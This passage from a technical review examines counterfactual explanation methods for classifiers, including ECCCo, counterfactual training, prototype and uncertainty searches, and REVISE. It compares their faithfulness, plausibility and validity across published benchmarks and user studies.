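The first term rewards the target class and the second keeps the change small. The third lowers the energy of x' for the target class, which raises its density according to the classifier, and the fourth penalises large prediction sets. The search starts from the original input and follows the gradient. It needs no Langevin samples, which are used only to calculate the unfaithfulness score.

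Altmeyer and colleagues used synthetic data to test counterfactuals for a joint energy model, a classifier that also learns the distribution of its inputs. With only the distance penalty, the counterfactual stayed close to its starting point. Adding the set-size penalty moved it away from the boundary, but it was still implausible. Adding the energy term instead made it both faithful and plausible, and using the set-size penalty as well mainly sped up the search.

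ECCCo needs no auxiliary model, but it has at least eight numerical settings:

| Setting | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Weight on distance | 0.1, or 0.01 for images |
| λ₂ | Weight on energy | 0.1 |
| λ₃ | Weight on set size | 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the dataset |
| Ridge penalty | Limits the size of the energy | 0, or 0.5 on one credit dataset |
| Learning rate | Size of each search step | 0.05 |
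| α, κ and T | Error rate, free set size and temperature | Fixed in advance |

Altmeyer and colleagues chose the λ weights by grid search, trying many combinations. For the real tabular datasets, this took 300 processors up to an hour and a half each. They left tuning the conformal settings to future work.

The user also has to reserve calibration data and decide when to stop the search. Altmeyer and colleagues stop when the gradient approaches zero, because stopping as soon as the class changes would leave the counterfactual near the decision boundary. A variant, ECCCo+, searches a space of principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, so the user also has to choose the number of components.

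ECCCo needs the classifier's gradients, and so does the sampling behind the unfaithfulness score. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore did not apply the method to decision trees, although they think its penalties could work with gradient-free searches.

### What ordinary training leaves open

A classifier's predictions do not determine its energies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of x to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The added function does change the implied density p_θ(x|y') and the energy term in the objective of ECCCo, a later method.

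A classifier for the two-class example gives the original class a score of 0 and the target class a score of 4x − 6, so its boundary is at x = 1.5. The table shows the effect of adding the same function to both scores. The last column gives the result of a search from x = 0 with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, absolute distance and no set-size penalty.

| Added to both scores | Classifier's density for the target class | Counterfactual |
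|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rises forever as x increases | None, because the search never settles |
| −x²/2 | Normal with mean 4 | 3.07 |
| −(x − 10)²/2 | Normal with mean 14 | 13 |

These three classifiers make identical predictions on every input, and a search without the energy term stops at 2.42 for all of them. With the energy term, one classifier has a counterfactual typical of the real target class, another has an absurd one, and the third has none.

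Ordinary training does not favor any of the three, since its loss depends only on the probabilities. An ordinary classifier's energies are therefore partly a by-product of its architecture and training procedure, and are weak evidence of what it uses to make decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that standard training may bring the implied density closer to the real one by accident, which would explain why the gradients of class scores often look meaningful. A joint energy model's energies are better evidence, because its training also fits the distribution of the inputs. In experiments by Grathwohl and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy to 92.9%, from 95.8% for a comparable ordinary network.

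The first row of the table may also help explain why Altmeyer and colleagues found that the energy term sometimes makes the search overshoot without enough regularisation. For an ordinary network trained on two well-separated synthetic clusters, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more than four times as far from real members of the target class as those found by the plain search. These counterfactuals may accurately reflect a network that has learned only a boundary, but they are not useful as advice.

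### When a realistic target matters more

A rejected loan applicant may care little about what the classifier has learned. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) write that applicants who follow a counterfactual's advice should end up with credit profiles like those of people who repaid their loans. If the classifier has learned poorly, a faithful counterfactual can lead to a profile unlike theirs, while one generated with an auxiliary model can lead to a similar profile and still be valid.

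In the last row of the table, the faithful counterfactual is 13, where the target class has almost no members. Artelt and Hammer's density floor would return 2.5, which the classifier also accepts. The applicant is better off with 2.5, but an auditor deciding whether the bank should rely on the classifier learns more from the point at 13, or from seeing that a faint change to a 9 makes the classifier label it a 7.

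The objection is therefore strongest when someone uses a realistic counterfactual as evidence that the classifier works sensibly. The counterfactual shows only that the classifier assigns one realistic input to the target class, and it may assign many absurd ones to that class too. Searching for both a faithful and a plausible counterfactual would help, since a large gap between them suggests that the classifier has not learned what the target class looks like.

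### What a prototype takes from the classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues did not test a prototype method, but their objection applies in part to Van Looveren and Klaise's. In that method, the labels come from the classifier, but the distances between points come from an encoder that usually has no connection to the classifier.

The classifier affects the prototypes only weakly, through the labels it assigns. If each prototype averages the whole class in the two-class example, classifiers with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.4 have target prototypes at 3.33, 3.89 and 4.11. Moving the boundary by 1.9 therefore moves the prototype by less than 0.8. The classifier has more influence on where the search ends, because the method returns a point that has just crossed the boundary.

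A prototype search can mislead people about which features the classifier uses. In the earlier house example, the classifier used only the number of bedrooms, and the plain search described it correctly by changing only that feature. The prototype search also raised the floor area, because expensive houses in the data tend to have both more bedrooms and more floor area. An owner who saw this result would probably conclude that floor area affected the valuation.

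Dropping the prediction loss further weakens the link between the counterfactual and the classifier, because the classifier then affects the direction of the search only through its labels. Measuring distances in one of the classifier's hidden layers might help, since those distances would also reflect what the classifier has learned. But the user would lose some protection against implausible results if that layer is sensitive to meaningless patterns.

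### Training the classifier to have plausible counterfactuals

Counterfactual training avoids the choice between faithful and plausible by changing the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues generate faithful counterfactuals during training and penalise the classifier when these differ from real members of the target class. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw some training inputs, and for each one a random target class and a real example x⁺ of that class.
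2. Search for a counterfactual x' with ECCCo, without its set-size penalty, until the target probability reaches a threshold or the steps run out.
3. Keep an early point from the same search, where no feature has changed by more than a small amount, as an adversarial example.
4. Update the classifier on ordinary training data, the counterfactuals and the adversarial examples.

The training objective is

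loss(f(x), y) + λ_div · [E(x⁺|y') − E(x'|y')] + λ_adv · loss(f(x_adv), y) + λ_reg · [E(x⁺|y')² + E(x'|y')²]

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second lowers the energy of real members of the target class and raises that of counterfactuals. If the classifier gives a strange image a higher score for "7" than a real 7, this term lowers the strange image's score and raises the real one's. As counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two effects cancel out. The third term trains the classifier to keep the original label after a tiny change to the input, and the last stops the energies from growing too large.

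The second term also lets the training data help determine any function of the input that is added to every class score. Such a function cancels out in ordinary training, but it doesn't cancel here because the second term compares scores for the same class at two different inputs. Joint energy models do much the same with Langevin samples instead of counterfactuals.

### Results on nine datasets

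Altmeyer and colleagues compared counterfactual training with ordinary training on the same small neural network, using ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals. The table shows how much counterfactual training reduced two measures of implausibility: the average distance to real members of the target class, and the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole sets of points. The last two columns give the share of searches that found a valid counterfactual.

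| Dataset | Reduction in distance | Reduction in discrepancy | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic) | 59% | 94% | 51% | 100% |
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | 26% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Moons (synthetic) | 20% | Not significant | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters (synthetic) | Not significant | Not significant | 98% | 86% |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
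| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| MNIST | 6% | Not significant | 100% | 100% |
| Adult | Not significant | 34% | 99% | 68% |

The gains in distance are largest on synthetic data with two features, and about 10% or less on most real datasets. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the weak result on Adult to its many categorical features, which made it hard to generate valid counterfactuals during training.

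The implausibility measures cover only valid counterfactuals. On Adult and the credit card data, roughly three in ten searches failed to find one after counterfactual training. These may have been the harder cases, and leaving them out could partly explain why the remaining counterfactuals look more plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals, and that a valid counterfactual is of little use if it requires very large changes to the input. Using ECCCo for both training and testing may also make the method look better than it is, since the classifier learned to handle the kind of search that later tested it.

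Accuracy on unaltered test data hardly changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network's accuracy on that dataset came partly from meaningless associations, because that accuracy dropped especially fast under adversarial attack. Resistance to such attacks improved on all the real datasets.

Counterfactual training can also make a classifier rely less on features that people cannot change, such as age. When such a feature is locked, the method copies the counterfactual's value for it into the real example before comparing their energies. The classifier is therefore not penalized for an implausible value of that feature and has to learn plausibility from the other features. With these features locked, the changes needed for a valid counterfactual shrank by 18% on average, but results ranged from a 66% reduction on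 Give Me Some Credit to a 35% increase on MNIST.

Comparing the search methods used during training gives some support to the original objection. ECCCo generally gave the largest gains in plausibility, while REVISE gave smaller gains and was more likely to make the counterfactuals less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to REVISE's dependence on its autoencoder. If the autoencoder makes a counterfactual realistic, the classifier's own mistakes are less visible in it, so training has less to correct.

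The method is sensitive to its settings, especially the weight λ_reg, and it slows training. A convolutional network on MNIST took 30 to 45 minutes to train instead of 15. Using the method only for the second half of training also worked, so an organisation might be able to adapt a classifier it already has. But the adapted classifier is a different model, and its counterfactuals do not explain decisions that the old one made.

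## Which methods do better in direct comparisons?

Schut and colleagues compared their uncertainty search with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search and with the original JSMA, the adversarial attack they had adapted. They used MNIST, the breast cancer measurements and Boston Housing, a table of statistics about Boston suburbs. They divided the suburbs into two classes at the median house value. Their classifiers were right 98.5% of the time on MNIST, 96.9% on breast cancer and 86.3% on Boston Housing.

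For each method and dataset, counterfactuals were generated for 100 test points with ten random seeds. The table shows the average IM1 (the ratio of autoencoder errors described earlier, where lower is better) and the average size of the change, which is the sum of absolute changes to all features. Standard deviations across seeds are in brackets.

| Dataset | IM1, uncertainty search | IM1, prototype search | IM1, JSMA | Change, uncertainty search | Change, prototype search | Change, JSMA |
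|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 (0.02) | 1.12 (0.06) | 1.11 (0.01) | 38.3 (3.5) | 47.7 (4.9) | 14.4 (2.3) |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 (0.04) | 2.81 (0.27) | 1.06 (0.01) | 2.57 (0.13) | 1.27 (0.09) | 1.23 (0.04) |
| Boston Housing | 0.85 (0.00) | 2.55 (0.08) | 1.50 (0.00) | 1.47 (0.02) | 0.73 (0.20) | 0.72 (0.01) |

The uncertainty search had the best IM1 on all three datasets. On MNIST it also changed the images about a fifth less than the prototype search, but on the two tabular datasets its changes were about twice as large. The standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of points to explain, because every seed used the same 100 points.

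JSMA does surprisingly well on IM1. It matches the prototype search on MNIST and scores far better on the two tabular datasets, even though Schut and colleagues included the attack as an example of a method that makes small changes without producing realistic explanations. Either the prototype search went wrong in this set-up or IM1 is a poor measure of plausibility on these data. Both possibilities weaken the evidence that uncertainty works better than prototypes.

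### A breast cancer score that did not reproduce

The breast cancer result conflicts with the prototype paper. Its IM1 of 2.81 is about three times the 0.94 that Van Looveren and Klaise reported there for the same version of their method, and it is worse than the 2.07 they reported for the plain search, which has no prototype.

Schut and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict. They used the original authors' code from the Alibi library, standardised the inputs as the prototype paper does, checked the settings and checked that the counterfactuals looked reasonable. The original test had only 19 points, so they also repeated their experiment with 19, but the score still did not match. They acknowledge that the original 0.94 is not significantly different from their own method's 0.89, so if the original figure is right, the two methods tie on this dataset.

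The settings may explain some of the gap. Schut and colleagues used Alibi's default prototype, the nearest example of the other class, which can be an outlier. But on Boston Housing they tried several settings and chose the tenth-nearest example, and the prototype search still scored 2.55.

The scale of the features is another possible explanation. Schut and colleagues rescaled features to run from 0 to 1 for their own method and JSMA, but for the prototype search they used features with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They do not say whether they converted the results to a common scale before measuring them. The scale also affects the measured size of a change. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, moving it by one standard deviation counts as 0.15 on that scale and as 1 on the other. If they did not convert the results, the prototype search's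 changes on the tabular data were much smaller than the table suggests.

### Was the MNIST test fair?

On MNIST, the prototype search scored 1.12, slightly better than the 1.21 that Van Looveren and Klaise reported for the same combination of terms. The reproduction is therefore sound, but several choices in the comparison put the prototype search at a disadvantage.

The target classes were chosen at random. Without an assigned target, the prototype search moves toward the nearest class, which is easier to reach. Schut and colleagues suggest this is why its images looked less realistic than those in the prototype paper. Random targets cannot explain the poor scores on breast cancer and Boston Housing, where there is only one other class.

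Schut and colleagues also used a single nearest encoding as the prototype (K = 1), following Alibi's documentation, while the original MNIST experiment averaged five. Van Looveren and Klaise had found that plausibility scores initially improve as K grows. Schut and colleagues combined the prototype with the prediction loss and the autoencoder penalty, although the prototype alone had scored best in the original paper, at 1.10. They tuned their own method on training images but did not tune the prototype search on MNIST, reasoning that they could take its settings from the original paper.

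The two searches also stop at different points. The uncertainty search continues until the target class has an average probability above 0.99, while the prototype search, with a confidence margin of 0, returns the smallest change that crosses the boundary. In the two-class example, the uncertainty search's rule led to 3.41 and the prototype search's rule to 1.91. Some of the difference in IM1 may therefore come from how far each method goes past the boundary. A large margin for the prototype search would have made the comparison more even. With two classes, a margin of 0.98 in probability corresponds to the same 99% confidence.

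### Did the methods explain the same classifier?

Adversarial training could have favoured the uncertainty search too. The code that Schut and colleagues published, *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Minimizing Uncertainty* (2021), comes with instructions for training two ensembles of 50 networks on MNIST, one with adversarial training and one without. The evaluation script takes both as inputs, and it is unclear from the instructions which ensemble each method explains.

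The paper's description suggests that the methods did not share a classifier. Schut and colleagues list adversarial training under their own method and say only that the prototype search used the same network architecture. If the prototype search explained an ensemble trained without adversarial training, some of the uncertainty search's advantage comes from the classifier, since their experiments showed that adversarial training improves IM1. Running all three methods on both ensembles would separate the effect of the search method from that of adversarial training.

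The published commands also train each network for 100 passes through the data, but the paper reports 50, so they may not reproduce the published numbers exactly.

The comparison does not cover CEM, the method that relies on an autoencoder penalty alone. On MNIST, Schut and colleagues always combined the penalty with a prototype, and on the tabular data they switched it off. They also did not report how many counterfactuals from each method were valid.

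The prototype search also had mixed results in the tests by Hvilshøj and colleagues and by Wielopolski and colleagues, described in earlier sections. These results make it less likely that Schut and colleagues simply ran the code badly, but they do not show whether the original breast cancer score on 19 cases was due to luck.

### A benchmark with different classifiers

Altmeyer and colleagues ran a larger benchmark when they introduced ECCCo, the method that uses the classifier's own energy. They compared it with Wachter's plain search, Schut and colleagues' uncertainty search, and REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, but not with a prototype method or one with a density floor. They had a stake in ECCCo, but not in whether the uncertainty search or REVISE did better, since they had no part in developing either.

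The benchmark covered eight datasets and several kinds of classifier. Each run drew 100 inputs and a random target class for each. The benchmark used 50 runs on synthetic and tabular data and ten on images. All searches stopped when the gradient approached zero rather than when the class changed, which should make the comparison less dependent on stopping rules.

The table shows results on California Housing for two ensembles, one of five ordinary networks and one of five joint energy models, which also learn the distribution of their inputs. ECCCo+ is the version that searches a space of principal components. Implausibility is a counterfactual's average distance to real members of the target class, and unfaithfulness is its average distance to samples from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. Lower is better for both.

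| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Uncertainty search | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

With ordinary networks, REVISE produced by far the most plausible counterfactuals. The uncertainty search was no better than the plain search, as the difference between them was 0.02 and the standard deviation across runs was 0.12. ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful but the least plausible, with an implausibility more than three times that of REVISE.

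This ranking depends on the classifier. With joint energy models, ECCCo's implausibility fell by almost two thirds and ECCCo+ matched REVISE. REVISE's score hardly changed, as one would expect if its realism came mainly from the autoencoder.

The results on Give Me Some Credit, a credit-risk dataset, were similar. With ordinary networks, implausibility was 0.63 for REVISE, 0.95 for the plain search, 1.21 for the uncertainty search and 2.13 for ECCCo. With joint energy models, ECCCo improved to 0.78, while the other three scores stayed the same.

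These results also test the idea behind the uncertainty search, that counterfactuals with confident predictions tend to be plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each counterfactual with the smooth penalty on the size of the prediction set. With ordinary networks on California Housing, the uncertainty search reduced uncertainty from 0.16 for the plain search to 0.10, but did not improve plausibility. With joint energy models, uncertainty fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and implausibility rose slightly. However, these ensembles had five networks without adversarial training, while Schut and colleagues used 20 networks with adversarial training for their tabular data.

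The uncertainty search's one clear advantage is sparsity. On California Housing with ordinary networks, it left 58% of the features unchanged, compared with 1% or less for the other methods. Its changes were also small, totaling 1.55, compared with 1.04 for the plain search, 4.76 for ECCCo and 5.45 for REVISE. Someone who wants advice with few changes might reasonably prefer it to REVISE, which achieves its plausibility by changing almost every feature.

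### How much do the unfaithfulness scores differ?

ECCCo's lead in faithfulness is consistent but small. On California Housing with ordinary networks, its score was about 9% lower (better) than the plain search's. Switching to joint energy models cut every method's score by more than half, so the choice of classifier mattered much more than the choice of method.

Altmeyer and colleagues also tried a version of ECCCo that searches for a point close to samples from the classifier, which is what the unfaithfulness score measures. Its unfaithfulness was 1.22 on California Housing with ordinary networks, compared with 3.69 for ECCCo. On MNIST it scored 0.10, while every other method scored between 0.24 and 0.25. This large improvement is partly circular, because the method optimises the score used to evaluate it. They dropped it because it was slow and struggled with plausibility, although it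 was more plausible than ECCCo on California Housing with ordinary networks, with an implausibility of 1.13 against 1.94.

The benchmark also tests ECCCo's two special terms separately. Without the energy term, ECCCo scored almost exactly the same as the plain search on California Housing, with an unfaithfulness of 4.03 and an implausibility of 1.12. The energy term is therefore responsible for both the gain in faithfulness and the loss of plausibility.

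Removing the penalty on prediction sets barely changed unfaithfulness, which was 3.70 without it and 3.69 with it. Because the full objective usually has the best score, Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that reducing uncertainty plays an important role in faithfulness. But on the two datasets they highlight in the main paper, the difference never exceeds 0.01, which is well within the variation between runs, so those results give the conclusion little support.

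### Averages that leave out the failures

Altmeyer and colleagues' main results average only over valid counterfactuals, so a method isn't penalized for failing on difficult inputs and may even score better if its few successes come from easy ones. This effect is largest on MNIST. The table shows results for a single ordinary network with 95% accuracy. The first two scores measure distance by structural dissimilarity, and the size of the change is again the sum of absolute changes.

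| Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Valid | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.247 | 0.344 | 100% | 40 |
| Uncertainty search | 0.247 | 0.303 | 4% | 8 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 86% | 225 |
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 100% | 131 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 100% | 176 |

Only 4% of the uncertainty search's counterfactuals were valid, about 40 images out of 1,000. It looks almost as good as REVISE on implausibility alone, but its implausibility averaged over all its images was 0.34, the same as for the plain search.

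With LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the uncertainty search had the lowest implausibility of all, at 0.289. Only about 1% of its counterfactuals were valid, so that average covers roughly ten images.

The search probably failed so often because it ran out of steps long before it reached a confident prediction. It altered about 1% of the pixels, or roughly eight per image. Pixel values in the benchmark ran from −1 to 1, so a total change of 8 corresponds to 4 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Schut and colleagues used, compared with 38.3 for their own counterfactuals. The results therefore show what can happen when the method runs for few steps on an ordinary classifier, and they are weak evidence about the method as its inventors designed it.

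Validity varied widely on the other datasets too. The next table shows the share of searches that reached the target class with the ensemble of ordinary networks.

| Dataset | Plain search | Uncertainty search | REVISE | ECCCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | 100% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Circles (synthetic) | 100% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Moons (synthetic) | 100% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
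| California Housing | 100% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 99% | 98% | 66% | 99% |
| German Credit | 95% | 44% | 39% | 96% |
| MNIST | 99% | 2% | 87% | 100% |
| Fashion MNIST | 19% | 5% | 14% | 92% |

REVISE often failed to reach the target class, even on simple synthetic data. On California Housing its results are plausible, but about one person in four gets no usable explanation. Including these failures raises its implausibility there only from 0.58 to 0.61, so the ranking stays the same, but a bank that owes every applicant an explanation would need a second method. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* cites an earlier study in which REVISE also failed on 22% of MNIST images.

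The German Credit results deserve little weight because the ensemble was right only 51% of the time. The results on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, are more informative. ECCCo reached the target class in 92% of searches, while the plain search did so in only 19%. Altmeyer and colleagues used the same stopping rule for all methods, so the energy term may have helped the search cross the decision boundary, not just go further beyond it.

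### When the scores disagree with the eye

Generative methods did not always produce the most plausible results either. On the separate clusters, with the ensemble of ordinary networks, implausibility was 0.07 for the plain search, 0.18 for REVISE and about 0.3 for the uncertainty search and ECCCo. On the circles, the uncertainty search did best at 0.25, followed by the plain search at 0.28. REVISE scored 0.43, even though its average left out its failures. An autoencoder has little to compress in a dataset with two features, so REVISE's advantage may depend on data with many related features.

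On MNIST, the implausibility score did not match the visual quality of the images. REVISE scored slightly better than ECCCo+, at 0.301 against 0.306, but Altmeyer and colleagues, who designed the score, judged the ECCCo+ images much better and described REVISE's as fairly poor. They attribute REVISE's poor results to the size of the search steps and not to the autoencoder, which rebuilt real digits well.

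Besides IM1, Schut and colleagues considered having experts judge the counterfactuals, as Dhurandhar and colleagues did with invoices. They decided against it because it is hard to do at scale and cannot be repeated every time someone adjusts the settings. They also considered checking whether a path that never crosses the decision boundary links the counterfactual to a real training example. This requires filling the space around the counterfactual with test points, which is impractical for images. Convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing a score during development, but the published ranking of these two methods is therefore not based on human judgement.

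### What people change in an image

Most research on counterfactual methods involves no users. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers, of which 36 included a user evaluation and only about 7% tested alternative methods against each other. They add that many of those studies had too few participants or weak statistics.

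The reviewed studies mostly compare counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation, or with none. Warren and colleagues gave people a simulated app that advises on drinking and driving, and found that counterfactual explanations improved their understanding of its predictions more than causal explanations did. Lim and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation and found that all of them helped, but that counterfactuals gave no extra benefit. Such results don't show whether a counterfactual should be close to the original input or typical of the target class.

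Delaney and colleagues addressed that question by having people make the explanations themselves. In two user studies, participants saw images that a classifier had misclassified and changed each one to explain the mistake. For example, if a self-driving car mistakes a round red postbox for a traffic light, someone might explain the error by drawing the postbox as a square. The images in the studies came from MNIST and from QuickDraw, a collection of simple doodles.

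They then generated counterfactuals for the same mistakes with Wachter's search, CEM, REVISE and the prototype search, whose prototypes averaged the five nearest encodings.

They compared the human and machine versions on three kinds of measure. Distance from the original image measures how small the change is. Several measures, including IM1, a local outlier factor and an uncertainty estimate, test whether the result fits the data. Similarity to prototypes measures how typical the result is of its class. They computed the prototypes for this last measure with MMD-critic, an algorithm that matches the distribution of the prototypes to that of the data as closely as possible, rather than taking them from the prototype search.

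People made larger and more meaningful edits than the smallest change that would work, and the results were closer to prototypes of the new class. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the machine explanations were not plausible by this standard, although all four methods were presented as ways to find explanations people would accept.

This is good evidence against judging a counterfactual only by how little it changes. It is weaker evidence for any particular method, because the prototype search was one of the four that failed to match people. Its prototype term pulls in the direction people seem to prefer, but the search still returns the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and people appear to go further.

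The task also partly shaped the result. Someone editing a drawing by hand works with whole strokes and cannot make a faint change to hundreds of pixels, so the participants could hardly have produced adversarial examples. They were also correcting mistakes, which means moving an odd-looking image towards the class it really belongs to. A rejected loan applicant is in a different position, because the classifier may be right and every extra change takes time or money. Finally, the study shows what people produce when they explain a mistake, but a different kind of explanation might teach them more about how the classifier works.
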